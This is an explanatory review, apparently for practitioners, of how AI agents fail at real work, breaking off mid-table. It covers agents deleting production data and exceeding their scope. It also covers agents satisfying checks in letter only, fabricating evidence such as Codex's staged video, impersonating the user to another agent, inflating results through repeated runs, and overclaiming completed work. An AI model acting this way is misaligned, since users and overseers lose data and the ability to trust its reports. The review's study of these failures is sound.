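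Agents also overreach when the user does want something changed. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, casually asked four agents to tidy a folder. It held two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Across 500 similar harmless tasks, the rate of unauthorized actions depended heavily on the harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing.

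These figures don't show how often agents overreach in normal use, because the researchers designed every task to tempt the agent and disabled permission checks. A person who rechecked 50 runs found about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic scoring acceptable. *SNARE* (2026), which also built tasks to provoke overreach, found it in 19.51% of 10,000 runs.

Agents can overreach much less often when the request states what they may touch. In a set of 76 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 3.9% of runs when the request spelled out the permitted scope and in 15.8% when it didn't. For GLM-4.6, the difference was 17.1 percentage points on these tasks but only 2.6 on a more varied set, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

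Agents also make the opposite mistake of stopping to ask about something the user has already decided. *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure*, a developer's account of working with agents, lists endings such as "Your call?" and "Execute or defer?" among the phrases to watch for. They sound deferential but make the user decide the same thing twice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, though that comparison doesn't show how many of the pauses were necessary.

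### Why reducing one can increase the other

A user tired of interruptions may add a rule such as "don't ask unnecessary questions". The agent has to judge which questions are unnecessary, so it can't follow this rule perfectly and may simply ask fewer questions.

Suppose a long task contains 100 choices, of which 20 need the user's input. A cautious agent asks about 16 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. After the new rule, it asks about 8 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. The user sees 32 fewer pointless questions, but the agent now guesses on 12 choices that needed the user's input instead of 4. A rule to ask whenever in doubt would reduce those guesses but add pointless questions. To reduce both kinds of error, the agent has to get better at telling the two kinds of choice apart. Rabanser and colleagues measured this same skill, discrimination, in agents' confidence ratings.

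Ji and colleagues' results show this trade-off. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs. It had the highest rate of correct, properly limited actions, at 36.8%, but also the highest rate of actions on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope, at 46.3%.

Training can improve agents' judgment about when to ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to make this decision, found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how often the decision to ask was correct. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that matched a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. The trained model found more gaps and asked fewer useless questions. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than a list of topics to ask about.

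When agents ask for approval too often, people can also stop checking what they approve. In a company study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 1,053 testers worked through sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic presented these results in support of its own product, but the survey by Wu and colleagues also found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so.

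### How stated rules fail within a session

Users can fill many gaps with explicit rules, but developers already correct broken constraints more often than any other error. One reason is the number of rules. If 30 rules apply to a task and the agent follows each of them 98% of the time, it follows all 30 only 55% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. This is true even if adding rules doesn't make the agent less likely to follow each one. A user who remembers the failure may then add yet another rule.

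Habits from training can also lead agents to break rules. Orchid wanted the agent to write a test, run it, show that it failed, and only then fix the code. A test that fails before the repair and passes after it is good evidence that the repair worked. The agent instead fixed the code first and then wrote a test that passed. After Orchid turned the procedure into a separate command and revised it many times, the agent usually complied but still sometimes fixed the code first.

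Banning a phrase may change an agent's wording without changing the habit behind it. *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* describes agents using "for now" to present unfinished work as a sensible compromise. After a ban on that phrase, an agent can write "in the interim" and still leave the work undone. The piece suggests, as a guess from experience, that training favors whatever brings a conversation to a neat close.

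An agent can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Orchid once gave an agent a new example input for a parser, a program that breaks data into its parts, and asked for a failing test. The agent wrote the test and made it fail by changing a random field in the expected result, so the failure had nothing to do with the parser. It then reported that it could start on the code.

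### The agent that read ten lines

In 2026, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, described a similar case and started a long argument. The author had written a hook that occasionally ordered Claude to reread a file of coding rules, to test whether reminders improved compliance. Claude had to open the file before doing anything else, even if the text was already in its context, and then print a sentence confirming that it had done so.

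Claude opened the right file each time and printed the sentence. But the file-reading tool has an optional line limit, and Claude began to set it. Successive readings covered 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines. The author noticed only after Claude broke one of the rules. The post explains that rule by analogy with a ban on peanuts for a user with a deadly allergy, but the real rules were about code, and nobody was in danger.

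Claude seems to have started shortening its readings when the hook fired twice in a row. It read the whole file the first time and only part of it the second time, when a full reading would have added nothing new. Later partial readings were less reasonable, because the hook was meant to refresh rules the agent had last seen some time ago.

The author considers this disobedience, because the order was explicit and the confirmation gave the false impression that Claude had read the whole file. Some commenters agreed that the agent should at least have objected. One compared the agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code for a computer, which stops and reports the faulty line when it can't carry out an instruction. Another thought the agent should have told the user that there were too many instructions and asked for the reasons behind some of them.

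Other commenters defended the short readings as sensible triage, because an agent has limited attention and an unexplained order in capital letters looks like a pointless formality. One said they would have skimmed the file too, as an employee, and expected that Claude would have read everything if the user had explained that lives depended on it. This commenter also worried that training Claude to obey every such order would do more harm elsewhere. Another argued that no current model can follow instructions all the time, so a lapse reflects a limitation of the machine rather than bad intent.

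The triage argument is convincing for the second reading but much less so for the confirmation. An agent that decides a full reading is unnecessary can say so in one sentence, and the user can then explain the rule or drop it. Claude instead printed the required sentence after reading ten lines, which removed the only sign the user would have had of its decision.

The author asked Claude for an explanation, and it replied that it had a bad habit of satisfying the check but not its purpose. This is weak evidence about the cause. The model writes its answer from the text in its context, much as an outside reader of the transcript would, and the user's question already suggests that it did something wrong. Orchid's agent agreed with the user both when it deleted the function and when it restored it. The line limits in the tool calls are much better evidence of what Claude did, but they don't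 show why.

The harness may also have contributed. A commenter who had recorded the traffic between Claude Code and the model reported that some reminders the harness adds don't appear in the stored transcript. The case doesn't show that the short readings caused the agent to break the rule, since agents also break rules that are fully in their context.

The author responded by forbidding partial reads, explaining the purpose of the hook and asking Claude to grade its own compliance. These changes were all made at once, so it would be hard to tell which one caused any improvement. It would be simpler for the hook to insert the whole file into the context, so that the agent couldn't choose how much to read.

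### From a wrong choice to lost data

Most wrong guesses waste some time, but a few destroy things that the user can't easily replace, usually because the agent had access to a production system, the live version that customers depend on. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a deployment task, destroying more than 1,200 records, according to Qu and colleagues.

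In 2026, an agent in Cursor running a Claude Opus model deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. Ji and colleagues report that the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. Qu and colleagues describe the task as a migration, which means moving data or changing its structure. The agent ran the destructive command without a request for confirmation. According to Jer Crane's account, which Qu and colleagues cite, the deletion took nine seconds. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so they were lost too, and the car-rental businesses were left without the system.

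Ji and colleagues class this as an incomplete instruction, since nothing in the request restricted the agent to staging. A clearer request might have helped, but the agent's access was a bigger problem. If its credentials had worked only in staging, the same wrong choice would have damaged only a test copy. Backups stored separately would have let the company restore its data. A confirmation prompt is a weaker safeguard, because tired users approve most of what they see.

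AI companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic's internal log describes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model taking initiative in a way the user didn't intend.

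Agents also seem to overreach most where mistakes spread furthest. In Ji and colleagues' tests, they exceeded the intended scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the target was contained, such as a branch or a build folder. The rate was 60% when the target controlled deployments and traffic, and 77% when it controlled shared infrastructure, where a setting for one service can affect many others. The infrastructure figure comes from only a few tasks. Still, Ji and colleagues sensibly recommend that a person approve actions on such systems, even if the agent works alone elsewhere. They also suggest having the operating system block the most destructive commands, which protects the data even when the agent guesses wrong and the person approves the command.

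## Reporting work as finished when it is not

Agents often describe unfinished or faulty work as done, which can make a wrong guess harder to repair. Such false reports made up 22.58% of the errors in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started from complaints about such reports and kept the cases in which the agent, once challenged, admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of the 339 claims they could classify, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after making real edits and running real checks.

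### How a false report arises

Agents can mistake a partial check for a full one. In one session, an agent ran a code checker but kept only one line of the output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The checker can print that line even when it finds errors, but the agent reported "All clean." A later check found an error.

An agent can also report its plan instead of the result. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the necessary code without displaying the tooltip. Another added calls to a routine that was supposed to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the routine discarded every command because each one began with a comment. This may happen because the agent's plan is already in its context, while checking the result takes another step.

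Sometimes the agent tests something easier than what the user needs. One agent tested a plugin's startup with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest it would have been more accurate to report that startup worked with a mock client but still had to be checked in the real program.

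### Luu's video of a bug

*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) describes a false report that persisted through several requests for proof. In 2025, Luu wanted to find the commit that had introduced a user interface bug. The code had no tests, so Luu asked Codex to search the commits between two dates. Codex first named a commit from after the end date, then gave one or two more obviously wrong answers before naming a commit that looked plausible.

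Luu asked Codex to prove or disprove its theory, and Codex replied that a test it had written confirmed the commit was the cause. Luu then asked for a video of the full application in the normal browser test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it didn't have permission to make one and instead offered a recording made with Playwright, a browser automation tool. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it.

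Something still seemed wrong, so Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had fabricated the evidence. It had built an artificial browser environment designed to show the fault and recorded that instead of the real application.

Each request seemed to require stronger proof, but Codex produced all the evidence itself, so it could satisfy every request without finding the cause. The only check that Codex had no part in exposed the problem.

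### A wrong explanation for a score of −1

Agents can be as confidently wrong when they explain a result as when they report one. In *Using Claude Code, May 2026*, okuvshynov (2026) used an agent to score programs that decide whether a data file is valid. Two of them scored −1 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 for random guessing, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

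Claude explained a score of −1 by saying that the labels must be swapped, so that "valid" meant "invalid". In fact, the programs were running out of time, and the scorer counted every timeout as a wrong answer. This was discovered after okuvshynov inspected the case and asked Claude to reproduce the failure. Both explanations fit the score, so Claude could not have found the right one by reasoning about the score alone, but running one of the programs could have shown which it was.

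Yang and colleagues found 25 claims in which an agent presented a possible cause as an established one. Such a claim can waste more time than a false report that work is finished, because the developer may start repairing something that isn't broken.

### Error, overclaiming and deception

Luu calls Codex's statement about permissions a lie. Whether a false report is an error, an overclaim or a deception depends on what was in the agent's context and why it made the claim, so each label needs different evidence.

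Comparing an agent's report with the finished work is enough to show an error in the report. The agent may have run the right tests and reported the results accurately, but still be wrong that the feature works because the tests missed a defect.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting an action or level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. An agent overclaims if it reports reading a file that it never opened, whatever the reason and even if its conclusions turn out to be right.

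A false report of finished work is deliberate deception only if the model also treated the claim as false and made it to mislead. Evidence of this might be reasoning that mentions a failed test and plans to hide it, or an experiment in which the false claim appears only when the user can't check.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a case that comes close to this standard. A second agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable noted in its reasoning that a new session might treat its instruction as coming from the user. It then issued a command to start another agent with a message in the user's name, which claimed that the user had written the review. The user had typed only "post". The harness blocked the command. An innocent mistake is unlikely because Fable stated the false message's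 purpose in its reasoning, though the message was aimed at another agent, not the user.

The evidence of deception is often less complete. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that when Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions, it gave slightly different numbers from those in its code. The false numbers made shortcuts look like honest solutions, and peralice calls this lying. The mismatch is enough to establish overclaiming. Deception is more plausible because the mismatch favored the model, but it isn't proven. Deception is also plausible but unproven in Luu's video, because it's hard to build a fake environment by accident, but Luu doesn't report any of the reasoning behind it.

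For most users, overclaiming is the most practical label, because they can check it without knowing the model's intentions.

### How often agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each task fitted in every model's context window. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. The table shows six of the models.

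| Model | Runs with every file opened | Incomplete runs: claimed to be complete | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
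| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |

Gemini's figures cover only two of the tasks because it refused the three that involved code. The agents should have disclosed the gap in their review, since the prompts required them to report how they scoped it. Still, failing to mention a gap is less serious than making a false statement, and a targeted search can be a sensible way to review code.

The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

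These rates don't apply to ordinary work, since the researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading after simpler tasks failed to produce the behavior reliably. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat whether or not the user had complained. Published rates differ widely because researchers count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
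|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training episodes of Claude Mythos 5.1 in which the final report clearly contradicts the agent's actions | 0.18% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Real sessions with severe overstatement of success | 1.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Real reports with at least one false or unsupported claim of any size | 37.24% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete test reviews that the agent explicitly claimed were complete | 52.8% |

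A user who reads agents' reports every day should therefore expect to meet small false claims often and serious ones occasionally.

Blatant cases have become rarer in Anthropic's models. In the same training environments, its classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. In a June test, Anthropic gave models transcripts that contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked them to summarize the work. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, but that figure covers every kind of misbehavior, not only false reports of finished work.

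Test results may not carry over fully to real work, because newer models often recognize tests. Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

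### Asking the agent to check itself

A user who asks an agent whether its work is really finished may get another false answer. When Luu asked for confirmation, the agent responded with a fabricated test. The model answers largely from the same context that produced the false report, including its plan, its assumptions and the checks that passed. If the agent tested the wrong thing, that context will show a successful test, and the agent may not run another. It can run new checks, but the same misunderstanding may lead it to choose the wrong ones again.

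A model reviews its own work more reliably when asked about something recorded in its context. Anthropic gave models problems whose answers were easy to leak. When asked directly, models that had seen leaked information admitted it in the vast majority of cases. But when the instructions only told Mythos 5 to report any leaks, it failed to do so in about 25% of episodes. A user is therefore likely to learn more by asking "Which files did you not open?" than "Is the review complete?"

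Dividing the work among several agents doesn't solve the problem either. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review, more runs covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, were still misleading.

### Review by a second model

A second model isn't committed to the first agent's plan, but how well it checks the agent's report depends heavily on its instructions. Yang and colleagues tested two ways of using GPT-6 Astra to review reports against the records of the work. One asked the model whether the report contained unfaithful claims. The other, FaithDetector, guided the model through each claim and the evidence for it, using error types the researchers had already identified.

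| | Simple request | Guided check |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims found | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| Alarms that were correct | 78.75% | 90.93% |

Even the guided check missed about one in eight false claims. The gap between the two methods may also be smaller than measured, because the same team designed the detector and made the judgments used as the answer key. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector and the judgments may share errors.

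In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five older models as judges of customer-service agents. No judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing, even with the full task specification. Confident phrases in the closing message, such as "successfully", made judges more likely to accept the work whether or not it had succeeded. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks, but it needed labeled examples from the same kind of work.

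Yang and colleagues may have gotten better results because they used a newer model that could search the records and check one claim at a time. A reviewer should therefore see the evidence as well as the report. Hiding who did the work may also help, since Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

Luu found that false bug reports fell substantially when several independent agents tried to confirm each one. Giving reviewers different roles, including a "contrarian", also helped, as did having one agent inspect a video while another inspected the code that produced it. Luu gives no figures for these methods, but the last method could have exposed the fake environment.

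### Tests written beforehand

When a test is written before the work starts, it is harder for the agent to fit the test to a faulty result, and the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. But tests can pass while part of the task is undone. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

Tests that the agent writes itself give weaker protection. A compiler engineer quoted by Luu describes such tests as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review." When okuvshynov's agent was asked to make its scoring program read each tested program's verdict from the printed output, it mistakenly stopped checking for crashes, so a program could print the right answer, crash and still pass.

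Luu prefers fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of varied inputs and checks that certain rules always hold. In Luu's experience, this finds more bugs and raises fewer false alarms than asking a model to look for bugs. The user still has to guide the model, because fuzzers that models write without guidance miss basic cases.

### Using the finished product

Trying the product tests the result the user wanted, and it exposed the problems with both Luu's video and the plugin that hung. Advani's data suggests that an independent check may reduce false claims of success. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, where only the agent could see and change the records. They did so in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. Telecom tasks also differ in other ways, and Advani cautions that more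 settings would be needed to show that the customer's check caused the difference.

Checking an agent's report mainly takes a person's time, but a false report found late also takes a lot of work to deal with. In Yang and colleagues' cases, dealing with one took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 more minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the time the user spent reading and writing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people also miss silent defects. Trying the product therefore helps most when the user knows which case to try.

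Suppose the agent in the web shop wrongly restores the old shipping policy and reports that all tests pass. If the owner asks it to check again, the tests will pass again. The shipping test predates the agent's change and checks for the old policy, so the wrong code passes. A second model will find the mistake only if it reads the version history. An owner who knows the new policy can find it in a minute by putting exactly €50 of goods in the basket, but a trial order of €60 would not reveal it.

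## Errors in research, analysis and office work

A coding agent can check its work by running a test suite, and the web shop's owner can check it by putting €50 of goods in a basket. Much office work has no such check. Suppose the owner asks an agent why sales fell in October. The agent could write five pages of figures about prices, advertising and the season, and mention only in passing that the checkout page stopped working on phones on October 12. Every sentence would be true, and no program would flag the report as a failure. Only someone who knows the business could see that the report barely mentions the answer.

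### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests agents on work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models each did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

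Epoch graded the results by hand against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements. Epoch would need 100% to hand a task over completely, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

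In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two score about the same on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, so a user could not have predicted this gap from the index.

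The exact size of the gap is less certain. With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, most of a 17-point difference could come from two tasks that went very well for one model and very badly for the other. Scores graded by hand also depend on the graders' taste, and another organization might care less about Epoch's chart style.

An agent can score about 82% and still produce almost no work that is ready to use. If an agent met each of 20 independent requirements 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 2% of the time. In practice, failures probably cluster in the harder requirements. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

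The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, agents may take over more of its work while the published result stays at zero.

### First attempts and missed findings

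Agents did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to decide what mattered. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Like okuvshynov's agent, which misdiagnosed a score of −1, this agent mistook a fault in the setup for a property of the thing it was testing. A researcher might have opened a few of the empty answers and seen that they had been cut off. But the experiment ran to the end and produced a number, so no error message prompted the agent to look.

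Agents also made mistakes in choosing what to present. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In the November round, models struggled to identify the key findings in their results. They also reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

Relying on a first attempt does less harm in programming than in report writing, because a failing test often forces the agent to try again. A report has no such test, so the agent has to notice for itself that a draft is weak. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and an agent with this preference may see little reason to revise.

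The same preference makes it harder to benefit from repeated runs. Suppose an agent writes an acceptable report 30% of the time. Five attempts would include at least one acceptable report 83% of the time. If the work were code with a reliable test suite, a program could find the good version, but a person has to read up to five reports to find an acceptable one. If a model chooses the report and does no better than random, the user still gets an acceptable one only 30% of the time.

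### Work that costs more to correct than to redo

Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried a smaller version of these tests in February 2026 and described the errors in more detail in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho used older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks.

The first task was to rebuild a website that lets visitors experiment with an economic model of automation. The model has more than 40 settings and is hard to compute reliably. Claude Code produced a working site with graphs, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's, and visitors couldn't compare settings. A visitor who didn't know the original could easily have mistaken the wrong predictions for the model's actual results.

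For the second task, Claude had to write an article about a survey of AI forecasts, using data Ho supplied. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. It also offered an explanation, without evidence, for why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Ho sent about 40 comments in two rounds. Claude fixed some problems, but new ones appeared, and Ho concluded that it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

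Repairs went better in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. When a transcript showed how an error ended, the agent had usually fixed it after the developer objected. An article is harder to repair this way because many of its faults are small and spread throughout the text. The writer has to find and describe each one, which can take longer than fixing it directly.

The third task, a routine one, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser, reported that a menu had not opened when Ho could see that it had. It then copied the text block by block. After a restart, it began reading the document from screenshots instead, which was even slower.

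ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text correctly but invented the footnotes and left some out. At one point its cursor rested on the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers, but the article was not sent and Ho was able to step in. Unlike most changes to a developer's files, sending the newsletter could not have been undone.

Ho found this third task surprising because it requires the least thought from a person. The agent may have struggled partly because it had to work through a screen. Epoch cites METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for METR's main tasks, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to three to eight minutes. Agents have improved a lot since February, but the example is still a good reason not to judge how hard a task is for an agent by how hard it is for a person.

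### Rediscovering a training method

A further problem in research is that nobody knows the right answer in advance. To get around this, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to solve a problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper the models had never seen. The agents had to invent a better method for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The human solution, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

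Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that train AI models. Each agent had to do the whole project, from the first idea through the experiments and analysis to the write-up.

Neither model came close to the human result. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training time, its method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

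Both agents nevertheless reported improvements. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, and random variation made some of the results look better. For example, suppose a new method has no effect, so it and the old method both average 60, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 61.5 on average, and the best of twenty about 61.9. If the agent compares its best run with a typical run of the old method, the new method will seem to gain 1.5 points or more. Rerunning the chosen version would expose the error, because the new run would score 60 on average.

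Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention repeated runs. The write-ups also described the agents' methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or already existed.

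According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognized that the repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores. This is stronger evidence of deception than Luu had for the fabricated video, where the agent's reasoning was missing. Owen and Bye still leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or acting incoherently. In each case, a person has to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

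The experiment also shows why a training score is a weaker check than a test suite. A test of the shop's shipping charge gives the same result whenever the code is unchanged, but a training score varies from run to run, so an agent can raise it without improving anything.

### Knowing the method and still falling short

Before Owen and Bye had finished, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the project's code for the method's name, but its write-up mentioned neither SDPO nor any other earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

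Neither model fully matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have difficulty both finding ideas and carrying them out. Fable 5.1's decision to give up supports this, since a few experiments can fail because the idea is wrong or because the agent implemented it badly, and a researcher who trusted the idea would check the implementation. The study covers only one human discovery, and agents might come closer to matching others.

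### Agents that finished the engineering but not the research

Most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose results a program can verify, which leaves out much of what researchers do. Some evaluators have instead sent AI-written papers to peer reviewers, but reviewers are overloaded and often disagree about the same paper. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies that used a different kind of grader.

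In the case studies, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected the research in both cases.

The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were well qualified to recognize an experiment that ran correctly but did not answer the question. But they may have been harder on an agent that chose a different approach from theirs. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Still, the agents finished the engineering but had their research rejected, which is consistent with Epoch's results from different tasks and graders.

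### Success by kind of research task

The research work that OpenAI's staff give agents is much more ordinary, and the results are better, although the success rates mentioned earlier vary widely by kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents had high success at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

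The lack of a test cannot be the only source of difficulty, because these results would then be reversed. Inference code is easy to check, since engineers can test it for speed and correct output, but it is hard to write because it has to be both correct and very fast on many machines at once. Monitoring a training run requires judging whether an odd reading matters, but it probably consists mostly of comparing readings with known signs of trouble. The tasks in the two groups may also differ in length, which would affect their success rates.

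Failures also cost money. OpenAI puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day. At this scale, a failed attempt can cost more than the time of the person who discovers it.

### Paid office and freelance work

Agents' results on office work range from parity with human experts to almost complete failure, depending on the test. The more favorable results come from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, such as writing legal briefs and preparing sales forecasts. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, experts compared an agent's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and rated the agent's as better, as good or worse.

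According to Epoch, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals on GDPval by February 2026, but attempts at Ho's three tasks failed in the same month. One reason for the difference is that GDPval's tasks are cleaner than most work, with the necessary material already collected. GDPval's grades also record which piece of work is better but not by how much, so an agent could reach parity by being slightly better than the professional half the time and badly wrong the other half, even though those errors would matter a great deal to an employer.

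The Remote Labor Index applies a stricter standard, under which an agent succeeds only if a client would accept its work. It uses projects from freelance websites, with the client's original brief and the work a human freelancer delivered. HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best score in mid-2026 was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork product. Sehwag, a researcher, gave HRD the example of a window design that looks attractive but has the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for. Sehwag also said that agents can complete parts of the projects but seldom a whole project reliably.

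According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, there were 240 projects, so 4.17% would be 10 accepted projects. The comment also attributes 45.6% of the failures to work below a professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. The file problems are more surprising, because an agent could often detect a missing or broken file by opening its work before delivering it.

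Such a low score is little evidence of how well agents write memos or update spreadsheets. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes the index's projects as multimedia work that takes people several days, and suggests that the first evaluations probably understated what the models could do. The best score was still below 5% after the evaluators improved the setup.

HANDBOOK.md tests whether agents follow a long company policy while using internal tools in five business areas. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 52.3%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%. Surge AI sells data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models still have much to learn. But the scores are consistent with the large share of broken constraints in the coding data.

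The tests differ mainly in what an agent has to do to succeed.

| Test | What the score measures | Leading result |
|---|---|---|
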